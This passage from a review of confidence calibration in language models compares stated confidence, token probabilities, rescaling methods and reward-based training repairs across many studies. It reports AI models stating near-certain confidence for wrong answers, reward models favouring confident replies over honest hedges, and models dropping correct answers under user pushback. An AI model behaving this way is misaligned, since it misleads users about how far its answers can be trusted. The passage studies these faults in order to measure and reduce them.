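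An area of 0.88 is also less impressive than it looks, because the area depends heavily on how many questions the model gets right. In the earlier example, seven of the ten answers were right. Ranking those answers at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an expected area of 0.70. Ranking them perfectly gives an AUROC of 1 and an area of about 0.94, which is only 0.24 higher than random.

### Weak discrimination on reasoning tasks

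Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about stated confidence. They measured AUROC on eight sets of questions covering arithmetic, dates, counting, common sense, sport, law and business ethics. The table gives averages over the eight sets for the plain one-stage prompt.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
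| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether their answers were right or wrong. The researchers suggest the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. GPT-3's token probabilities did somewhat better than its stated numbers, but their AUROC was still only about 0.6.

If stated confidence hardly moves, calibration depends mainly on accuracy, and the two papers mostly differ in how hard their questions were. With the plain prompt, which left no room for written reasoning, GPT-3.5 solved only 28% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K while stating high confidence, for an ECE of 0.66. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 80% and cut ECE to 0.10, but AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55, so stated confidence became worse at picking out errors. With written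 reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of these problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was low, at 0.064, but its scores were all the same and so could not separate mistakes from correct answers.

The quiz questions in the other study suited GPT-3.5 much better. On TruthfulQA, where it struggled, its ECE of 0.389 was close to the 0.377 that Xiong and colleagues found on average. Tian and colleagues found that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, but the adjustment was too small. The two papers may compute ECE differently, since Tian and colleagues describe theirs as an average "(squared)" error.

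The standard of comparison matters too. Tian and colleagues judged stated confidence against ten samples, whereas Xiong and colleagues counted any ECE above 0.25 or AUROC below 0.6 as a serious shortfall, whatever the alternatives scored. When they did compare stated confidence with sampling, on five of the sets and with GPT-3.5, sampling was clearly better at ranking:

| Method | Average ECE | Average AUROC | AUROC on GSM8K |
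|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with reasoning, stated number | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.548 |
| One call, several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 | 0.585 |
| Agreement among five answers with reasoning | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.927 |

The gain was largest on mathematics, probably because faulty working tends to produce a different wrong number each time. On professional law, agreement reached only 0.656. Asking for several guesses gave the lowest average ECE and used a fifth as many calls. But GPT-3.5 got only 23% of the GSM8K problems right that way, because the prompt again left no room for working.

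Developers have since replaced all the models that received these scores, and newer models vary more. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to test stated confidence on a private set of multiple-choice questions, and two models beat its human tester. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.103 and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than if it had always said 50%. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

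Calibration is also still worse on harder questions. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. On medical exam questions, which the models mostly answered correctly, ECE ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. On the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, where every model scored below 33%, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

### Why listing alternatives may help

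Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where experiments had found that people become less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. Listing alternative answers may have a similar effect on a model, because those answers become part of the text it bases its confidence figures on.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They argue that a model which knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt presents, so it may give 60% to each of two incompatible birth years for the same person. To correct this, they have the model rate several rival answers separately, then divide its confidence in the chosen answer by the total, which turns 60% into 50% in this case. Prompting for several guesses does something similar in one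 call, because it puts the rival answers side by side before the model gives its numbers.

Another explanation is that asking for several guesses simply leaves less probability for the first. Lower numbers improve an overconfident model's calibration even if the model learned nothing from comparing the guesses. GPT-4's results fit this explanation well. On SciQ, where its one-stage number was too high, asking for four guesses cut ECE from 0.201 to 0.056. On TriviaQA, where that number was already accurate, four guesses raised ECE from 0.024 to 0.041. For GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, four guesses nearly halved ECE, but the area under the accuracy-coverage curve fell from 0.545 to 0.455.

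Wu and colleagues found much the same with newer models on SimpleQA. Asking for three guesses improved calibration and left accuracy and ranking largely unchanged. Their own score gives a right answer its stated confidence $s$, a wrong answer $s + \ln(1-s)$, and an abstention zero, so a mistake scores −0.19 at 50% confidence and −3.6 at 99%. Asking for three guesses raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from −2.97 to −0.25, which means that the model made far fewer errors at near-certain confidence. Adding a second call to reconsider the confidence figures lowered the score for all five models tested.

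### What rescaling can repair

The usual way to correct the scale is to fit a function to marked answers. One choice is temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues applied to their preference-trained model. It amounts to dividing the log-odds, $\mathrm{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, by the temperature $T$. Platt scaling instead multiplies the log-odds by a number $a$ and adds a constant $b$, then converts the result back to a probability with the inverse function $\sigma$:

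$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c)+b\bigr).$$

With GPT-3.5's one-stage number, temperature scaling cut ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, but on TruthfulQA only from 0.389 to 0.256.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves a limit that may explain the difference. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number, which never changes their sign, so a confidence above 50% stays above 50% at any temperature. A stated 90%, for example, becomes 50.5% at $T = 100$. If a model always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time, its ECE must therefore stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. The smallest model in Shen's study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so its floor was 0.276. The best temperature left an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling reached 0.060 because its added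 constant $b$ can lower every score. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -2$, for example, 90% becomes 29%.

Neither method can improve the ranking, because both functions are strictly increasing (provided $a$ is positive). Any cut-off on the new scale selects the same answers as some cut-off on the old scale. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), the measure of ranking was identical before and after temperature scaling.

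Isotonic regression, another popular method, fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow an irregular relationship between confidence and accuracy, but it gives every score on the same step the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about 5, leaving fewer possible cut-offs.

Rescaling can calibrate a confidence score without making it useful. Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to GPT-4o mini's scores on SimpleQA, where it answered about 9% of questions correctly. ECE dropped from 0.886 to 0.036, and the decision score rose from −3.86 to 0.001, almost the same as a system would get by abstaining every time. A user would learn not to trust the model on such questions but would get little help finding the few right answers.

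Standard temperature scaling needs an extra step when a model states probabilities for a whole list of options. The method expects raw scores, which it turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* that doing this to numbers that are already probabilities flattens them, so a split of 99% to 1% becomes 73% to 27% before any correction begins. Taking logarithms first avoids the problem. With this step, temperature scaling reduced Claude 2's ECE from 0.145 to 0.072 on a task of sorting voice commands into 60 categories.

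Recalibration needs few marked answers. *Pinocchio* (2026), which trains a separate estimator to predict whether a model's answers are right, cut that estimator's ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 by Platt scaling on about 100 marked answers. But the marked answers have to come from the same model and the same kind of question. Shen fitted temperatures to 14 combinations of model and task. The average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with a separate temperature for each task, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each combination.

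Cut-offs transfer just as poorly. Shen chose cut-offs on science questions that should have kept errors below 20%, then used them on TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded that limit, by between 1 and 31 percentage points. Rescaling on TruthfulQA itself reduced Gemma 3 12B's excess from 13 points to 1, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B stayed 30 points over. Its stated confidence ranked correct answers above wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.519), so rescaling could do little to help.

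## Reward models that favour stated certainty

When a model states nearly the same high confidence for every answer, rescaling cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones, so the source of the high numbers matters. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of one suspected source, the training stage in which a reward model replaces human judges.

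### Ratings before and after preference training

The researchers took two published pairs of models, each with an instruction-tuned model and a version trained further on human preferences. In the Llama 3 pair (8 billion parameters), the further training used a reward model and PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm for learning from its scores. In the Tulu 2 pair (7 billion), it used DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies and needs no separate reward model.

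All four models answered CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The instruction-tuned models used a fairly wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave ratings near 10. Five other question sets showed the same pattern.

Preference training changes many things at once, so this comparison can't show why the ratings rose. The researchers suspected the reward model, because its scores determine which replies the training reinforces.

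### The same reply with two confidence ratings

To test this, they used RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better "chosen" reply and a worse "rejected" one. They added a request for a confidence rating to each prompt and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each reply. Ratings were random whole numbers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. The reward models then scored pairs of replies in four conditions.

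| Condition | Pair of replies | Which reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | Chosen against rejected | Usually the chosen one |
| Reversed ratings | Chosen with a low rating against rejected with a high one | The rejected one much more often than before |
| Chosen reply only | The same reply with a high and a low rating | Usually the high rating |
| Rejected reply only | The same reply with a high and a low rating | Usually the high rating |

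The condition with only rejected replies is the most informative. The two texts contain the same poor reply and differ only in the confidence rating, so a reward model should prefer the one with the low rating. All the reward models tested favoured the high rating, though to different degrees. The preference was weaker but remained when the researchers removed the request for a rating from the prompt.

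However, a rejected reply isn't always wrong. One prompt is about how to clean a car thoroughly, and the rejected reply gives sensible advice. The request is also for confidence in the reply's "accuracy or helpfulness", so a high rating there isn't clearly a mistake. A later study used questions with a single right answer, which give a cleaner test.

### How the bias reaches the trained model

The replies that people compare to train a reward model rarely include a confidence rating, so the model has little chance to learn that a poor reply should come with a low one. But it can learn that people like a confident tone. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined this kind of preference data in *Relying on the Unreliable* and found that annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

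An experiment in the same paper suggests that annotators might mark hedges down because a hedged answer is less useful to someone who wants to settle the question without looking it up. Participants saw difficult trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up. They relied on the system nearly 90% of the time when the answer opened with words such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when it opened with a plain statement. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

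During PPO, the reward model scores the language model's replies to many prompts. Suppose some replies end with "Confidence: 9" and others with "Confidence: 4". If the reward model gives the same answer a higher score when it ends with the 9, PPO makes the 9 more likely, and over many rounds the 4 becomes rare. The bonus for the 9 doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so stated confidence rises for right and wrong answers alike, which harms discrimination as well as calibration.

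Leng and colleagues tested this account by training Llama 3 with PPO in several ways, each time on 20,480 prompts. One run used ordinary prompts. Another added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, so that the reward model's bias could affect the ratings directly. The table gives results for questions answered without written reasoning. Its last two rows show results for fixes that the next part explains.

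| Version of Llama 3 | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO, some prompts request a rating | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| The same, with a retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 | 47.0% | 0.399 | 0.581 |
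| PPO with an adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 | 44.6% | 0.349 | 0.486 |

Llama 3's ECE fell after plain PPO in nine of twelve comparisons, which covered six sets of questions, each with and without written reasoning. ECE probably fell because accuracy rose in all nine. For Llama 3, these figures don't support Leng and colleagues' statement that plain PPO made calibration worse.

Changes in the ratings are more informative. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. On TruthfulQA, this gives estimates of 87% for the instruction-tuned model, 89% after ordinary PPO and 99% after PPO with rating requests. On CommonsenseQA, the estimates are 93%, 94% and nearly 100%. Training with the biased reward model can therefore push ratings close to 100% when it includes rating requests. Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect in this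 experiment, and the ratings were already far too high before it began.

### Two repairs

The first repair retrains the reward model. For each prompt $x$, take the chosen reply $y_c$ and the rejected reply $y_r$, and make a copy of each with a high rating $h$ and a low rating $l$. The reward model $R$ then learns to minimize the average of

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c,h)-R(x,y_c,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_r,l)-R(x,y_r,h)\bigr),$$

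where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The first term is small when a good reply scores higher with a high rating, and the second is small when a poor reply scores higher with a low one. This uses only existing preference labels, so nobody has to check which answers are true.

On GSM8K, with written working, the retrained reward model gave better calibration and accuracy than PPO with rating requests. ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191, and accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.0%. But AUROC rose only from 0.504 to 0.550, so the ratings were still little help in finding the wrong answers.

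The other repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score. A program removes the confidence line from the reply before the reward model scores it, which gives an unbiased reward $\hat r$. It also keeps a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for training becomes

$$r=\hat r+w(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5).$$

The researchers set $w=2$. If the running average is 1, a reply with a score of 2 gets a reward of 2.8 with a confidence rating of 90% and 1.2 with a rating of 10%. A poor reply with a score of 0 gets −0.8 with a rating of 90% and 0.8 with a rating of 10%. A rating of 50% leaves the reward unchanged.

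This version gave the lowest ECE in the table, but its AUROC on TruthfulQA was below 0.5. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 also slightly reduced general quality, lowering the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 8.03 to 7.87. On GSM8K without written working, where the model solved only about a tenth of the problems, ECE stayed near 0.8 with either repair.

Adding the rating terms to DPO produced a larger improvement in ranking. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K with written working, AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Further DPO on the same data without the rating terms gave an AUROC of only 0.595 and an ECE of 0.346, so extra training does not explain the whole gain.

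Neither repair trains the model to state the correct number. The retrained reward model learns to score high confidence above low confidence for good replies, but not that an answer with a 70% chance of being right should get 70%. The adjusted reward has the same weakness, and it is more severe. Because this reward is linear in $s$, the best rating is 10 when the model's expected score is above average and 0 when it is below.

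### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models still penalize expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a later version of RewardBench, on questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers lower with this hedge than without it, whereas a model that rewarded honesty about mistakes would score them higher. Adding the hedge to right answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

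The researchers also attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. They correlated this preference with whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first. The correlation ranged from almost zero to 0.35, so label preference was weakly related to correctness in the better reward models.

Fein and colleagues' own repair needs no retraining. They compare the reward model's internal activity on answers with different confidence labels, find the directions that distinguish the labels, and subtract these from the activity before the model computes its score. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the two models based on Llama, full subtraction lowered the correlation, from 0.35 to 0.13 and from 0.27 to 0.10, probably because it also removed useful information. Half-strength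 subtraction avoided the loss. They did not train language models with the repaired reward models, so it is unknown how much of the benefit would carry over to those language models.

### Why stated numbers could still beat token probabilities

These results are compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was better calibrated than answer frequencies in models trained on human preferences. Tian and colleagues compared those two signals in the same finished model, while Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence before and after training.

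Training can make a model's stated confidence less calibrated and still leave it better calibrated than the token probabilities, if it damages those more. For example, suppose that training raises the expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.20 to 0.25 and that of token probabilities from 0.05 to 0.30. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that the probabilities of preference-trained models were badly miscalibrated. A full test would measure the calibration of both throughout the training of a single model.

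The advantage of stated numbers also depends on the measure and the kind of training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model only to get answers right. Its stated numbers and the token probabilities of its answers had almost the same ECE (0.37 and 0.36), but their AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.72.

### Other possible causes

Since the Llama 3 model's ratings were already too high before preference training, the reward model can't be the only cause. Researchers have proposed several others. (The chat format and circuits that raise confidence are separate matters, because they concern how a finished model produces its number.)

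One possible explanation is the text that models learn from. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research on how people express uncertainty. People treat multiples of five as round numbers and use them when they don't know or need an exact value, while a figure such as 52% implies precision. A model that imitates human writing would do the same, which fits Xiong and colleagues' observation that models mostly give multiples of five. But rounding only explains small differences, such as 85% instead of 87%. For training text to explain why a model says 85% instead of 40%, the percentages in that text would also have to be mostly high, or at least higher than the model's accuracy.

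Damani and colleagues' results give some support to the view that overconfidence starts early in training. They started with a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, which got 39.7% right on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Its ECE was 0.53, so its average stated confidence was about 93%, as high as that of the instruction-tuned Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA.

Instruction data may add to the problem. If the example replies rarely express doubt, a model trained to copy them will rarely express it either. The Llama 3 figures are consistent with this. After instruction tuning alone, the model solved 55% of the GSM8K problems when it wrote out its working, and its average stated confidence was about 98%. But these figures don't isolate the effect of instruction data, because a base model may be just as confident. Isolating it would require tuning the same base model on two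 sets of examples that differ only in how often the replies express doubt.

Kalai and colleagues offered another explanation in 2025, arguing that tests which give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to answer every time. This can explain why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it then states 95% confidence, since these tests don't score stated confidence.

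The same arithmetic applies when the right-or-wrong mark is the reward. This is how developers usually train reasoning models, which write a long chain of working before they answer. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA and asked for a confidence figure only afterwards. Accuracy rose to 63%, while average confidence rose from about 93% to 100%. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The reward did not depend on stated confidence, so the rise in confidence was a side effect. It was fairly small because confidence was already about 93%.

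### Why a Brier reward should help

If the reward takes account of the stated number, it can make accurate confidence the most profitable kind. A proper scoring rule is a way of marking probability forecasts in which a forecaster gets the best expected mark by stating the true probability. The Brier score is one. Damani and colleagues subtract it from the usual mark for a right answer:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

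where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with 100% confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right. The expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = q^2-2pq+p = (q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

Subtracting it from the expected mark $p$ gives

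$$E[R]=p-p(1-p)-(q-p)^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when $q=p$, so for any answer, stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and only 0.20 when it states 100%. When the model states the true probability, the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

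Without the mark for correctness, the model could avoid all penalties by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, the best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $-p(1-p)$, which is zero for an answer certain to be wrong and −0.24 for one with a 60% chance of being right.

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score, for example, puts no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, then has an expected reward of $0.5+\log 0.5$, or about −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. The model would again do better by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem, and that other scoring rules with bounded penalties do too if the reward for correctness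 is large enough.

### Training with the Brier reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one, both or neither of the passages needed to answer each question, so the model often lacked the necessary facts. They prompted the model to give its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of the uncertainty and then a confidence figure. The table compares the resulting model with one trained on right-or-wrong rewards. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

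| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and removed nearly all the calibration error there. AUROC also rose, which rescaling the confidence scores could not have achieved. On unfamiliar questions, calibration was still poor, with an ECE of 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

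Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the trained model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and its average reply shrank from 249 tokens to 113. When they asked the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Widening the range of ratings first

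A calibration reward can only act on confidence values that the model states. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three recent open models, including Qwen3-8B. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and even for wrong answers, the stated confidence clustered at a few high values.

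They show why this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The training signal for $c_i$ is then

$$\pi_i(u_i-J).$$

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores far better under the Brier penalty than stating 95%. But if a model nearly always states 95%, and states 30% only once in a thousand times, the training signal is about 0.0004. If it stated 30% a fifth of the time and 95% otherwise, the signal would be about 0.07, or 160 times as strong.

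Confidence therefore adjusts too little to difficulty. After training with the Brier reward, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but only 9.7% less confident on average.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each answer's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 60% were right, a right answer gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The average target is still 60%, since $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.6$. For many questions, the model's answers are all right or all wrong, so 61% of the targets are 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore draw equal numbers of examples for each target value. They train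 the model to state the target after every answer, but to imitate the reasoning of right answers only.

The table gives averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
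| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Brier reward alone | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone improved calibration on unfamiliar questions but made ranking worse on them. Adding the Brier reward afterwards corrected this, and the combination had the best ECE and AUROC on both groups of questions. Wang and colleagues also combined CalibSFT with four other calibration rewards, and average ECE and AUROC improved each time. The 50 answers per question are needed only during training. Afterwards, the model states its confidence in the same call as its answer.

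## Confidence in the model's own answers and in a user's

Turning a base model into an assistant changes both its training and the format of its input. The chat format puts markers around each message to show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, point out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format. The loss of calibration in those studies could therefore have come from the training, the format or both.

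### Training and the chat format

To separate the two, the researchers tested six open models in three versions each: the base model, and the instruction-tuned model with and without the chat markers. The questions came from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. At this stage, confidence was the probability a model assigned to each option's letter. The table shows ECE.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no chat format | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
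|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, training raised ECE by 0.131 and the chat format raised it by another 0.027. The effects differed between model families, and for the two Llama models the chat format raised ECE about as much as training did.

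Training was also the main cause of miscalibration when the researchers asked the models directly how confident they were. It added 17.6 points to the expected calibration error (ECE) of P(True), while the chat format added 1.6. For stated percentages, training added 15.6 points and the chat format added 5.9.

### The same answer in two places

The chat format matters more when the answer's position varies. In the central test, the researchers showed a model a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, or in the user's message. They then asked for P(True), a percentage, or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers in equal steps of about 17 points. They repeated this for every option of every question.

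The table shows how many points higher the average confidence was when the answer stood in the assistant's turn.

| Model | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

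Every difference is positive and statistically significant, but the differences in Llama 3.1 70B's percentages and phrases are very small. Qwen3 4B's P(True) rose by 16.4 points, but its ECE stayed almost the same, which can happen only if some of its scores in the user's turn had been too low.

The gap also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, where the averages ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points. Every model showed it in at least one setting. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B's P(True) rose by 36.6 points, while Qwen3 30B's percentages and phrases changed by about one point. On MMLU, confidence from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, rose by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods.

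A program compared the probabilities of all the permitted replies, corrected them for how likely each reply was without any question, and chose the reply with the highest corrected probability. The resulting percentages and phrases were therefore not quite what a user would have read.

### What scoring every option does to the numbers

Three quarters of the MMLU answers in this test were wrong, and the models would not have chosen most of them. This raises ECE well above what a user would meet. One option in four is right, so average accuracy over all options is 25% however much a model knows. If the confidences in a question's four options add up to $S$ on average, with 1 standing for 100%, then average confidence is $S/4$ and

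$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;\frac{|S-1|}{4}.$$

Only one option can be right, so $S$, the sum of the confidences across the options, should be 1, or 100%. When the answers were in the assistant's turn, the sum averaged about 198% for P(True) and 315% for percentages. Those totals imply an ECE of at least 0.25 for P(True) and 0.54 for percentages, which is most of the measured 0.29 and 0.61.

A user sees only the answer the model picks, and in the chat format these models picked the right option 73% of the time. Their confidences across the four options totaled 315%, an average of 79% per option. A model that gave every option 79% would have an ECE of 0.54 over all options but only 0.06 on its chosen answers. Real models are probably more confident in the answers they choose than in the rest, so their ECE on chosen answers should be higher than 0.06, but the test doesn't measure it.

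The rise in confidence may also be smaller for answers that a model has chosen. It was largest for wrong options that the models rated close to zero when they appeared in the user's turn and as high as 60% when they appeared in the model's own. A model is usually confident in an answer it has chosen, so its confidence has less room to rise.

### A bias towards its own answers, or distrust of the user?

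Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the gap an "ownership bias" and attribute it to a model treating having given an answer as a reason to believe it. But the same gap would appear if models were less confident in whatever a user asserted. Comparing the two positions can't show whether confidence is too high for the model's own answers or too low for the user's.

The closest condition to a neutral one in their data is the instruction-tuned model without chat markers, where the answer is in neither the user's turn nor the assistant's. Its average ECE for P(True) was 0.272, much closer to the 0.288 for the assistant's turn than to the 0.190 for the user's. Confidence stated as percentages or phrases shows the same pattern. This is a poor baseline because removing the markers takes the models out of the format they were trained on, but taken at face value, the results favour distrust of the user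 as the explanation.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". Some prompts also included advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, and showing it raised confidence by 21 points. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the rates were 31.3% hidden and 33.2% visible, so showing the answer reduced switching only when it was presented as Gemma's own.

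Gemma did not discount the advice either. Given the adviser's stated accuracy, Gemma's confidence moved 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify when the adviser disagreed, and 1.1 times as far when the adviser agreed. If Gemma generally distrusted others, the first ratio would have been below one. However, the adviser was another model, which is not quite the same as a user.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to an MMLU question when the user's next message argues for a wrong option. The seven models tested did so 48.7% of the time on average. Adding only a note to that message, saying that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session, raised the average to 55.7%. The rate rose for all seven models, by between 0.5 and 18.7 points.

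Models also seem to give more weight to a user's opinion than to another AI's. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) gave models a position they had not preferred on a moral dilemma. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when the prompt attributed it to the model's own previous answer, 44% when the prompt attributed it to the user, and 17% when the prompt attributed it to another AI. The differences were much smaller in newer models. Moral dilemmas have no right answers, so the differences may not be the same size for factual questions.

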